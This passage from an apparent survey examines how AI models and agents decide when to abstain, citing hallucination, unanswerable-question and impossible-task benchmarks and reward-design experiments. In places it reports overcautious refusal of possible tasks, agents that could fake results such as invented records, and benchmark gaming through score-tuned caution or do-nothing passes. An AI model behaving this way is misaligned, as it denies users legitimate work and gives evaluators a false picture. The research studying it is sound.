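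That makes calibration error useful for interpreting a high hallucination rate. Fable 5.1 answers wrongly on about two-thirds of the questions it fails to get right. It may assign high confidence to those answers, or it may assign them low confidence but have a low threshold for answering. Jackson and colleagues tend to treat low hallucination rates as a sign of good calibration, but a poorly calibrated model can also have a low rate if it often declines to answer. Asking for a confidence score with each answer would help separate these cases.

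The Intelligence Index does not use this information. It gives 10% of the total to HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from the exam. Artificial Analysis runs the official prompt, which asks for a confidence score, but counts only the right answers. A wrong answer earns zero whether the model's stated confidence was 5% or 95%, and so does a blank. A model therefore does best on the index if it guesses freely on HLE-Diamond but declines to answer when unsure on AA-Omniscience, even though both test expert knowledge.

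Both tests consist of separate questions with short answers, so a model only has to choose whether to answer or decline each one, as with the question about coal coke. HalluHard uses conversations with several turns, and a model's place on AA-Omniscience may not carry over to them. Later replies can build on an early mistake, so a model also has to notice when something it has already said was wrong. A long reply contains many claims, including some the user never asked about, and a model can decline to make one of them while still making the rest.

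### Tuning a model to the score

A developer can lower a model's hallucination rate without improving its knowledge of its limits, by making it decline any additional questions. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Such a model could reach that rate by declining nearly every question, and its Net Score could not have been below −1, however little it knew.

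The Net Score is harder to improve in this way, but only for models that are right more often than wrong. If a model withholds half of its answers at random, its score moves halfway to zero. GPT-5 would have risen from −10 to −5, and nearly all the models in the first round would have gained similarly, but Fable 5.1 would fall from 46 to 23. As models have climbed above zero, the benchmark has therefore become a better test of whether they withhold the answers that are likely to be false.

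When Google updated Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrong answers fell from 40 to 22 per 100 questions, while right answers fell only from 56 to 55. If the model had reached 22 wrong answers by declining at random, it would have kept only about 31 right ones. The new model was therefore declining mainly questions it would have got wrong, unless it learned enough new facts to make up for the right answers it withheld.

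The figures don't show whether the update gave the model a better estimate of its own reliability or only taught it to act on an estimate it already had. The second is quite possible, because Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than its decisions to abstain did. Training a model to act on that confidence would improve its control without improving its monitoring.

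A developer could also train a model to be cautious only when a prompt looks like the one in AA-Omniscience, whose wording Jackson and colleagues published. Artificial Analysis checks whether companies have trained their models on the published answers by comparing scores on published and private questions. Across 86 models, the average difference was 0.2 points and the correlation was 0.991, so there is little sign of such training. But this comparison would not detect caution triggered by the prompt, because both sets of questions use the same prompt. Rewording the prompt, or adding a sentence that makes guessing worthwhile, would be a better check for that.

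## Impossible questions and impossible tasks

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so declining one reflects a gap in the model's knowledge. Other tests use questions with no good direct answer, or tasks that nobody could finish as given. To do well on these, a system must detect that something is missing or false.

### Six kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench*, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. Some of the questions are answerable and some are not. The researchers sorted the unanswerable ones into six overlapping groups:

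| Group | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Nobody has chosen a host yet |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | He didn't write it |
| Stale | What is the audience score of the latest season of *The Rings of Power*? | It may have changed since the model's training |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? | It depends on the criteria |
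| Underspecified context | A counselor advised Betty and James. Who wants to major in science? | The text gives no clue |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | Which team do you mean? |

OLMo 7B, a small model, replied that Orwell finished *Tom Sawyer* in 1939, and then gave a publication date in 1938.

To test maths and science, the researchers copied ordinary exam problems and deleted everything before the final question. One resulting question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, but gives neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its base.

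These groups test rather different things. A web search could answer the question about *The Rings of Power*, so declining it reflects a limit of the system, whereas no search will reveal the host of the 2050 Olympics. The subjective questions partly test conversational manners. Qwen 2.5 32B answered the question about inventors by noting that the choice was subjective and then listing several candidates, which the researchers give as an example of good abstention. A model that named only one inventor would have failed, though some users would prefer that reply.

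A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. On a test sample, it agreed with human labels 88% of the time and identified 83% of the replies that people had labelled as abstentions. Its instructions included whether the tested model should have abstained, which could bias its classifications, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

### Larger models and reasoning models

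The table shows the average results for some of the 20 models. R1 Distill is Llama 3.3 70B with extra training in reasoning, and s1.1 is Qwen 2.5 32B with similar training.

| Model | Answerable questions it got right | Unanswerable questions it declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
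| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| R1 Distill | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 | 80% | 43% |

The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but it declined only two more of every hundred unanswerable questions. Results varied far more between datasets than between model sizes. Models were almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions, but some hardly ever abstained on medical questions with the patient's details removed.

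In two pairs of models, reasoning training raised accuracy by 3 and 5 percentage points but lowered abstention by 20 and 28 points. *AbstentionBench* describes the average drop as 24%, meaning 24 percentage points. Relative to the original models' abstention levels, the drops were about 30% and 39%.

On the ladder problem, for example, s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the problem didn't give the ladder's length. It tried several lengths, including 5 and 6 metres, wrote that it was going in circles, and then answered 6√2 metres per second. The researchers found that both reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while working and then gave a definite answer.

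The cause is less clear. The researchers suspect training that rewards only right answers, and they tested this on Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The stage that used such rewards lowered abstention by 2 points in the small model and 1 point in the large one, so it probably doesn't explain drops of 20 points or more by itself. R1 Distill and s1.1 learned mainly by imitating examples of written reasoning, and few of those examples may have concluded that a problem couldn't be solved.

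The test itself may have added to the effect. The researchers cut off the reasoning at about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and then made the model answer. For s1.1, they also inserted the words "Final Answer:", which prompt the model to answer even if it hasn't found a solution. But allowing more reasoning before the cut-off generally lowered abstention or left it unchanged, so the models weren't simply running out of time. With o1, more reasoning had no consistent effect.

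Answering could also have been reasonable. The ladder question came with four options, including the right answer to the original problem, and mentioned no penalty for guessing. When the researchers added general instructions to say "I don't know" or ask for clarification where appropriate, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, with little increase in needless abstention. Part of the failure therefore came from how the models interpreted the user's request.

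All 20 models date from 2024 or early 2025. The best evidence on 2026 models comes from tasks for agents, where reasoning seems to help. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that turning on a model's reasoning mode consistently made it better at detecting impossible tasks. The study explicitly instructed its models to check whether each task was possible, so the contrast with the 20 earlier models may come from the instructions, the newer models or the type of task. Still, the result shows that written reasoning need not make abstention worse.

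### Stopping the reasoning early

If a model writes in its reasoning that information is missing, software that reads the reasoning could stop the model before it answers anyway. Xie, Wang and colleagues tested this idea in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026). They collected models' reasoning on 400 school maths problems and on versions of the same problems with information removed. They used the differences to compile 102 phrases that suggest information is missing, such as "impossible to determine" and "without the details". They then measured how often each model used these phrases on solvable problems, and stopped the model when it used them unusually often compared with that baseline.

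One of their two rules treats the phrases like buses arriving at a stop. If the average gap between phrases is *μ* tokens and the standard deviation of the gaps is *σ*, then after *t* tokens a model working on a solvable problem should have used about *t*/*μ* of them. For *N* observed phrases, the rule calculates

*Z* = (*N* − *t*/*μ*) / √(*tσ*²/*μ*³)

and stops the model if *Z* is too high. Suppose *μ* and *σ* are both 200. After 1,000 tokens the expected number of phrases is 5, and the bottom of the fraction is about 2.2. If the rule makes ten checks and should wrongly stop no more than 5% of solvable problems in total, the limit for *Z* is about 2.57. The model can therefore use 10 of the phrases by that point, but the eleventh stops it.

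The other rule uses the density of phrases, meaning their number divided by the tokens so far. It records the highest density that each solvable problem produced and sets a limit that, say, 95% of them never exceeded. The table shows its average results for 12 openly available reasoning models:

| Test set | Unsolvable problems declined without help | Unsolvable problems stopped by the rule | Solvable problems stopped by mistake |
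|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 6.8% | 70.9% | 5.4% |
| UMWP | 9.0% | 48.7% | 5.5% |
| MiP | 1.1% | 73.4% | 3.2% |
| MMLU maths | 0.5% | 75.3% | 2.6% |

The rule also cut the number of tokens models used on unsolvable problems by between 41% and 70%. It performed worst on UMWP because many replies ended before the first check, at 250 tokens. Prompts were much less effective. Telling models to answer only if confident, or to criticise unreasonable problems, left abstention at about 10% or less on every set except MMLU, where it reached 12% and 15%.

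The rule's value depends on how often people ask unsolvable questions. If they make up 1% of the maths questions a service receives, then at the MMLU rates the rule would correctly stop about 0.75 of every 100 questions and wrongly stop about 2.6. Correct stops outnumber wrong ones only when more than about 3.4% of questions are unsolvable.

The rule is a separate filter and doesn't give the model a new ability. It can't identify the missing fact, and a developer still has to decide what the system should tell the user. But its success shows that the models' own reasoning often contained enough evidence to justify stopping. To estimate a rough upper limit, Xie, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the test problems themselves. Their rules caught 82% to 85% as many unsolvable problems as that classifier did.

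### Tasks that agents cannot finish

An agent that fails to notice a problem can alter a file or place an unwanted order, as well as make a false statement. Two influential tests of agents have long included some impossible tasks.

In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) created 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. One task is to find the shop's contact number, which the site doesn't provide. Others are impossible because the user lacks a permission or the site lacks a feature. The expected reply to these tasks is "N/A" or an equivalent. The published success rates imply that 36 tasks, or 4.4% of the total, are impossible.

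The researchers ran GPT-4 with and without a hint to stop if it believed a task was impossible. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, and the last row shows a hypothetical agent that gives up on every task.

| Agent | Possible tasks completed, of 776 | Impossible tasks recognised, of 36 | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the hint | 67 | 28 | 11.7% |
| GPT-4 without the hint | 101 | 16 | 14.4% |
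| Always replies "N/A" | 0 | 36 | 4.4% |

With the hint, GPT-4 recognised 12 more impossible tasks but completed 34 fewer possible ones, and it wrongly called 54.9% of the possible tasks impossible. It scored higher overall without the hint only because possible tasks were much more common. If half the tasks had been impossible, the same success rates on each kind of task would have given it an overall score of 43% with the hint and 29% without. The computer science students who tried a sample of the tasks recognised every impossible one and completed 77% of the rest, so people did not face the same trade-off.

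*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach with ordinary desktop programs. Of its 369 tasks, 30 (8.1%) are impossible because they depend on a feature that developers have withdrawn or that a real user wrongly believed existed. An agent gets full credit for these by choosing an action called FAIL. An agent that chose FAIL every time would have scored 8.1%, which is higher than the scores of 21 of the 26 tested combinations of model and input format. The best combination scored 12.2%.

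Some OSWorld tasks later became impossible by accident. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that no automated process checks whether the benchmark's tasks are feasible. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. Some of these tasks may still have been possible, with only the scoring broken. But if a change removed a feature that a task needed, an agent that correctly chose FAIL would have received no credit.

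Developers can also build the hint into an agent. In *CURA* (2026), an agent that operates a computer, the planner's prompt includes a note that some tasks may need an app or feature that doesn't exist, and a field for explaining why. The prompt still requires a plan, so that the agent can attempt the task before giving up. An agent with this prompt may recognise more impossible tasks than the same model would without it, so its score is a poor guide to whether the model would raise the problem unprompted.

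### The agent that did nothing

Choosing FAIL at least commits an agent to a judgment. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, an agent could pass the impossible tasks without judging anything. For example, an agent should refuse when a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark checked whether the database was unchanged at the end, which would be true after a refusal but also if the agent had never read the request.

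Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks were impossible in this sense. An agent that had no knowledge of ticketing rules and only returned empty replies therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

The GPT-4o agent's score is hard to interpret for the same reason, because a single success rate can't distinguish a competent agent that never refuses from an incompetent one that rarely does anything. If the agent passed none of the impossible tasks, it must have completed 35 of every 62 possible ones, or 56%. But nearly all its passes may have been on impossible tasks, in which case it completed almost none of the possible ones.

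The auditors found a related flaw in WebArena, where the language model that graded "N/A" tasks accepted an empty reply. In both benchmarks, requiring the agent to explain why it couldn't finish the task would remove the unearned credit.

### Taking something away

Later benchmarks make possible tasks impossible by removing something the tasks need. Cheng and colleagues remove tools. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt tasks from four existing benchmarks, then removed the tools that every successful attempt at a task had used. For example, if every successful attempt at a purchase used a payment tool, the new version had no payment tool. This produced 1,036 tasks. People checked 283 of them and confirmed that more than 94% of those were impossible.

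The researchers told each model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting and to reply STOP if it wasn't. The table shows how often five of the nine models carried on with impossible tasks, and how many of the original tasks they completed:

| Model | Carried on with an impossible task | Completed a possible task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% |
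| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% |

On tasks from τ-bench, which involve long conversations and chains of tools, DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on 99.1% of the time. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate of carrying on from 54.6% to 17.5%. The split may help because the planner has to match the whole task against the available tools before the executor acts.

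GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B were the best of the nine models at stopping but completed the fewest possible tasks. Cheng and colleagues take GPT-5.5's results as a sign that it is better at telling possible tasks from impossible ones. But it might just stop more readily. Needless stops and failed attempts both lower the completion rate, and the paper's four measures don't separate them.

*Agentic Self-Awareness*, from Salesforce, does separate them. It takes ordinary command-line and online customer service tasks and creates blocked versions with a missing requirement, conflicting instructions, or a problem that appears only once the agent has begun. In one blocked task, the user asks the agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. An agent might notice and report this, or it might invent the other six.

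To get full credit on a blocked task, an agent must identify the problem, avoid faking a result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason. On 64 blocked command-line tasks, an agent based on GPT-5.5 identified the problem in 54 but met all the requirements in only 26. The 28 tasks where it identified the problem but missed full credit weren't all cases of reckless behaviour, because an agent also lost credit for abandoning a task in the wrong way.

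The researchers then tried to close the gap without retraining the model. An automated search repeatedly changed the agent's instructions and surrounding software and kept the versions that scored best. When it selected only for success on blocked tasks, the command-line score rose from 45% to 94% on the tasks used in the search. But in customer service, the selected version still got 8 of 32 new blocked tasks right, and its success on new possible tasks fell from 19 out of 32 to 9.

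A second search gave equal credit for completing possible tasks. On new customer-service tasks, the version it selected got 10 of the 32 blocked tasks right, completed 19 possible ones, and did not needlessly abandon any possible task. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gain from 8 to 10 blocked tasks could be chance. The fall from 19 to 9 completed tasks in the first search is clearer evidence of the risk of rewarding abstention alone.

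The Salesforce researchers also tested software that wrote the abandonment notice itself. A simple scoring rule would have given that system credit on 53 of the 64 tasks, though the agent hadn't written any of the notices. The researchers gave it no credit because they wanted to measure the agent's own decision. Google DeepMind's framework, which covers whole systems, would have counted the software's contribution.

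### Pairing each impossible task with a possible one

A test of knowing when to abstain should pair each impossible item with a similar possible one, and report both how often the agent abstains when it shouldn't and how often it fails to abstain when it should. An agent that always abstains, or never does, will then fail at least half the items.

An impossible item and its solvable twin should differ as little as possible. AbstentionBench pairs its maths and science questions with versions that have all the background deleted, which can leave an obvious fragment. One of its biology questions asks only where "they" met and where "the chain" is heading. A model could learn to decline such questions just because they are short or oddly worded. Changing the number of recoverable records from eleven to five leaves the request looking the same, so the agent has to check the files.

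Averaging the scores on the two halves of a paired test can hide a large gap between them. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, each with one impossible task and one possible task. One agent handles 90 of the impossible tasks correctly and completes 30 of the possible ones, while another manages 60 of each. Both average 60%, and an agent that always stops averages 50%. If a pair earns a point only when the agent gets both tasks right, the first agent can earn at most 30 points, the second can earn at most 60, and the agent that always stops earns none.

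Common statistical summaries have the same weakness. AbstentionBench reports recall (the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines), precision (the share of its abstentions that were appropriate) and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two). On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, always abstaining gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 score of 67%. A model with R1 Distill's recall of 46% could score no more than 63%, even if it never abstained needlessly. F1 would therefore rank it below a model that refused every question, even if it answered most of the answerable questions correctly.

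Precision also changes with the mix of questions. A model that declines 70% of unanswerable questions and 7% of answerable ones has a precision of 91% if the two kinds are equally common, but only 50% if answerable questions are ten times as common. The two abstention rates don't depend on the mix, so they are more useful to report.

Evaluations should also count needless abstention separately from failure. In three reruns on solvable command-line tasks, the version of the Salesforce agent selected only for abstention completed 55.6% and needlessly abandoned 4.4%. The version selected for both goals completed 63.7% and needlessly abandoned 0.7%. Fewer needless stops therefore account for less than half of the difference in completed tasks, and the rest comes from attempts succeeding more often.

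### Is this self-knowledge or reasoning?

Recognising an impossible question often takes only the reasoning that a possible one requires. The ladder problem is a good example. If the ladder is *d* metres long and its base is moving away from the wall at *v* metres per second, then by Pythagoras' theorem and a little calculus, the top is sliding down at

*v* × √(*d*² − 9)/3

metres per second when it is 3 metres above the ground. With *d* = 5 and *v* = 1, that is 1.33. With *d* = 5 and *v* = 3, it is 4. Anyone who can derive the formula can see that the answer depends on two numbers the question doesn't give. They need to understand ladders, not themselves.

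The same is true of the shop's missing phone number and the five records. A definition of general intelligence that includes mathematics, reading and problem solving therefore already covers much of this skill, even if its tests don't. In Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, for example, the maths items reward only solved problems. Adding unsolvable versions of those items would test the skill as part of mathematics, without a separate category for abstention.

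One objection is that better reasoning should then bring better abstention, yet R1 Distill and s1.1 became more accurate and abstained less. But s1.1 detected that the ladder's length was missing, and GPT-5.5 identified most of the blocked tasks. These systems often lacked control, the step from detecting a problem to acting on it. A reasoning test that scores only final answers would penalise this failure without identifying its cause. To find out whether a system understands a problem, evaluators have to examine what it detected as well as what it did.

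A system needs self-knowledge to tell "this can't be done" from "I can't do it". Removing a calculator makes a sum impossible for an agent that can't multiply, but not for one that can, so each agent has to know what it can do unaided. Cheng and colleagues found that several models gave correct answers even without the tools a task supposedly required. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from the original benchmarks.

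An agent also needs self-knowledge to interpret a failed search. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a signed contract exists somewhere in a company's files. If the agent's searches find an existing file 90% of the time, then after one failed search the chance that the contract exists is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) = 29%

and reporting it missing is reasonable. If its searches succeed only half the time, the chance is still 67%, and it should keep looking. Both agents have the same evidence about the files, an empty list of results, and can draw the right conclusion only if they know how well they search.

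## Stating the rule and training the rule: do models follow it?

A benchmark can state how it scores errors and abstentions, as Kalai and colleagues proposed, but this helps only if models act on the information. Some researchers have tested this by changing the stated rule and checking whether the model's decisions change with it. Others have built the rule into training. Training experiments can also test whether scoring makes models guess, which the benchmark evidence left open, because researchers can train copies of one model under different rules and compare them.

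### One line in the prompt

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave small open models Kalai and colleagues' rule at several thresholds. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, so answering had the higher expected score when the chance of being right was above *t*. Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four families, OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The test had 1,000 short factual questions, and Moon used 500 of them to compare prompts.

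At *t* = 0.75, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. Moon then added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." With the same questions, models and stakes, abstention rose to 91%.

| Average abstention | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

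A model that follows the rule should decline more questions as *t* rises. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 is equivalent to raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 9. With that change, abstention instead fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

Abstention had almost no room to rise from 93%, but it did not rise from 24% either. It rose by at most 3.4 points in four other open models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line. Wording had much larger effects. Abstention was 9% at *t* = 0.75 when the prompt asked for a reply of a few words, and 55% when the prompt gave no threshold but permitted the answer "I don't know".

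Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent across thresholds. If a model declines a question at *t* = 0.5 because it thinks its chance of being right is below 50%, it has no reason to answer the same question at *t* = 0.9. Without the added line, the average checkpoint reversed itself this way on 13.5% of questions, and the worst on 40.1%. Moon cautions that not all of these reversals are failures to follow the rule, since random variation could cause some, and stating a threshold might itself change a model's estimate.

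Reversals were rare with the line included. Those decisions would even comply with the rule if the models estimated that nearly every answer they could give was less than 50% likely to be right. The final version of OLMo 3 abstained on almost everything, and its best guesses on those questions were right 32% of the time, so it was not far too pessimistic on average. But an instruction about thresholds does not help a model that has the same low confidence on every question.

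### Giving the model the probability

A model can fail to follow a threshold because it misjudges its chance of being correct or because it doesn't apply the rule to that estimate. To separate these causes, Moon supplied the probability so that the model didn't have to estimate it. The model saw a question, one of its own answers and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%". It had to give the answer or abstain under a stated threshold, *t*. At 70%, the model should answer when *t* is 0.5 and abstain when *t* is 0.9.

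Moon measured how much the models' probability of giving the answer fell when *t* rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Moon then subtracted the change in cases where the right decision was the same at both thresholds, such as a stated probability of 20% or 95%. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores *t* scores 0. The average score was 0.037.

Poor self-knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation. The probe is imperfect, because the responses of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about as much on their own view of the answer as on the stated probability. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182. Two larger models did better even with the question present, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when they had to decide about their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9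 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Their ability to compare two numbers in a prompt did not lead them to compare a stated threshold with their own uncertainty.

### Applying the threshold from outside

Ordinary software can apply the threshold when the model doesn't. Moon asked each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Moon then adjusted these probabilities using questions with known answers, and released an answer only if its adjusted probability was above *t*. This filter answered 46% of questions at *t* = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, while the models with the "I abstain" line answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. At *t* = 0.5, the filter scored 0.092 points per question more than always abstaining, compared with 0.025 more for the models with the line. At the higher thresholds, the two methods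 scored nearly the same.

For those results, Moon had adjusted the probabilities on the test questions themselves. The filter did much worse on unfamiliar questions. When Moon adjusted the probabilities on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and tested the filter on PopQA, which includes facts about obscure subjects, it answered 29% of questions at *t* = 0.75 and scored below always abstaining. With the two sets swapped, it was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at *t* = 0.5. Presumably the same level of confidence corresponds to different accuracy on different kinds of question. A filter like this answers fewer questions as *t* rises by design, so its response to the stakes is not evidence about the model, although its score does depend on how well the model assesses itself.

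### From small models to frontier ones

Moon's models are much smaller than the systems at issue in debates about AGI, and size seems to matter. In three families, the larger model responded more to the threshold in the probe. OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters also scored well above always abstaining at *t* = 0.75, which none of the 12 small checkpoints did. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stakes rose, though not enough.

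Other evidence on frontier models is less favourable. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The questions covered school maths, medicine and graduate-level science. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones scores −910. The two groups used different questions and prompts, so comparing their results doesn't establish how far frontier models can follow a stated rule, and Moon's −0.8 points shouldn't be taken as an estimate for them.

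However, Moon's small checkpoints do show that a high abstention rate is not enough to establish that a model of any size is following a rule. They abstained on nine questions in ten regardless of the stakes.

### What right-or-wrong rewards do

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question and a grader scores each one. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, this process never makes abstention more likely. When a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. If the group also contains a right answer, the abstentions score below average and become less likely.

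Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared this reward with one that has three levels. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on questions that came with retrieved documents. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. In the right-or-wrong version an abstention also earned −1, and in the others it earned −0.5, 0 or 0.5. If an abstention earns *r*, answering pays when *p* − (1 − *p*) > *r*, so the threshold is (1 + *r*)/2. The table combines the results on CRAG, the test set for the data they trained on:

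| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| −1 (right-or-wrong) | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

The trained rows all used the same model, questions and training method, and each increase in the reward for abstaining produced more abstention and fewer errors. This is direct evidence, previously missing from the debate about leaderboards, that a scoring rule used in training changes how readily a model guesses. The experiment did not test whether public leaderboards determine which rules companies use.

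Other kinds of training can have a similar effect. In all four of Moon's model families, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose after preference optimisation, the stage that teaches a model to give the replies that judges prefer. The average rise was about 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but their measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. With a penalty of 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining would score 3.1, and the model trained with a reward of 0 would score −1.6.

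The extra abstentions were concentrated on hard questions. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the model with the neutral reward declined 84.5% and got 15.5% wrong, while the right-or-wrong model got nearly all of them wrong. On school maths, which was not part of its training, the neutral model declined only 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%. An older method teaches a model to imitate the reply "I don't know" on training questions that it never got right in 256 attempts. A model trained this way declined 91.3% of the maths problems and solved only 2.4%.

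### A specialist for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for errors instead of the reward for abstaining. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition maths, and the outcome depended on the penalty used in training. The scores below are per 100 problems and are calculated from their results.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score, *L* = 0 | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 10 |
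|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Each of these copies does best under the penalty it trained with. An examiner who used only one penalty would rank one copy as more capable than the others, although they all started from the same model and trained on the same problems. Training may have changed which problems they can solve, but their ranking reverses when the penalty changes, so most of the difference must lie in when they answer.

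### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also pay for accurate self-assessment without involving abstention. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model answer every question and state its confidence *q*. They then added a Brier term to the usual reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A stated confidence of *q* = 0.9 earns 0.99 if the answer is right and loses 0.81 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected Brier penalty is smallest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*(1 − *p*). The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. The Brier term alone would not work, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating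 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the evidence was sometimes incomplete. With the right-or-wrong reward, the model got 63.0% right and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.37 on average. With the Brier term, it got 62.1% right and the gap was 0.03. After right-or-wrong training, the model's stated confidence predicted which of its answers were right no better than chance. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after right-or-wrong training and 0.21 with the Brier term.

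The model trained with the Brier term never has to output "I don't know", so a test that counts abstentions would give it no credit. However, anyone can set a threshold on its stated confidence and adjust it as needed. Mohamadi and colleagues found that their specialist models scored higher than a similar confidence-reporting model whenever errors were penalized, so this flexibility may lower scores.

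### Can one model learn to follow any threshold?

A single model that could read a threshold in the prompt and adjust to it would be more impressive. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to train this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) by stating a random threshold with each question and setting the penalty to match. The model's refusal rate hardly depended on the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on a mixture of penalties, and it responded only weakly to them.

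*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the first failure to the way many training methods normalize rewards. They subtract a group's average reward and then divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a group has one wrong answer and three abstentions. If the penalty is 1, the average is −0.25 and the wrong answer is 0.75 below it. If the penalty is 9, the wrong answer is 6.75 below the average. But the standard deviation is also nine times larger, so after the division both come to −1.73. The model receives the same correction either way and can't learn from it that the stakes differ.

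He and colleagues left out the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds so that the largest penalties would not make training unstable. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their version of Qwen3-4B increased its abstention from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A single model can therefore learn to adjust to the stakes, but this one did not adjust enough, since a target of 0.9 requires at least 90% accuracy.

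Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues got a weaker result in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). They trained and scored Qwen3-14B by giving it 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Dividing by 1 − *t* turns this into the familiar scoring with *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). They ran four variants of the training three times each, using thresholds (*t*) of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and tested the models on TriviaQA at 0.65 and 0.85. Before training, the model answered 79.4% of the test questions and was wrong on 42.9% of those. The most successful variant reduced these figures to 27.6% and 22.1%.

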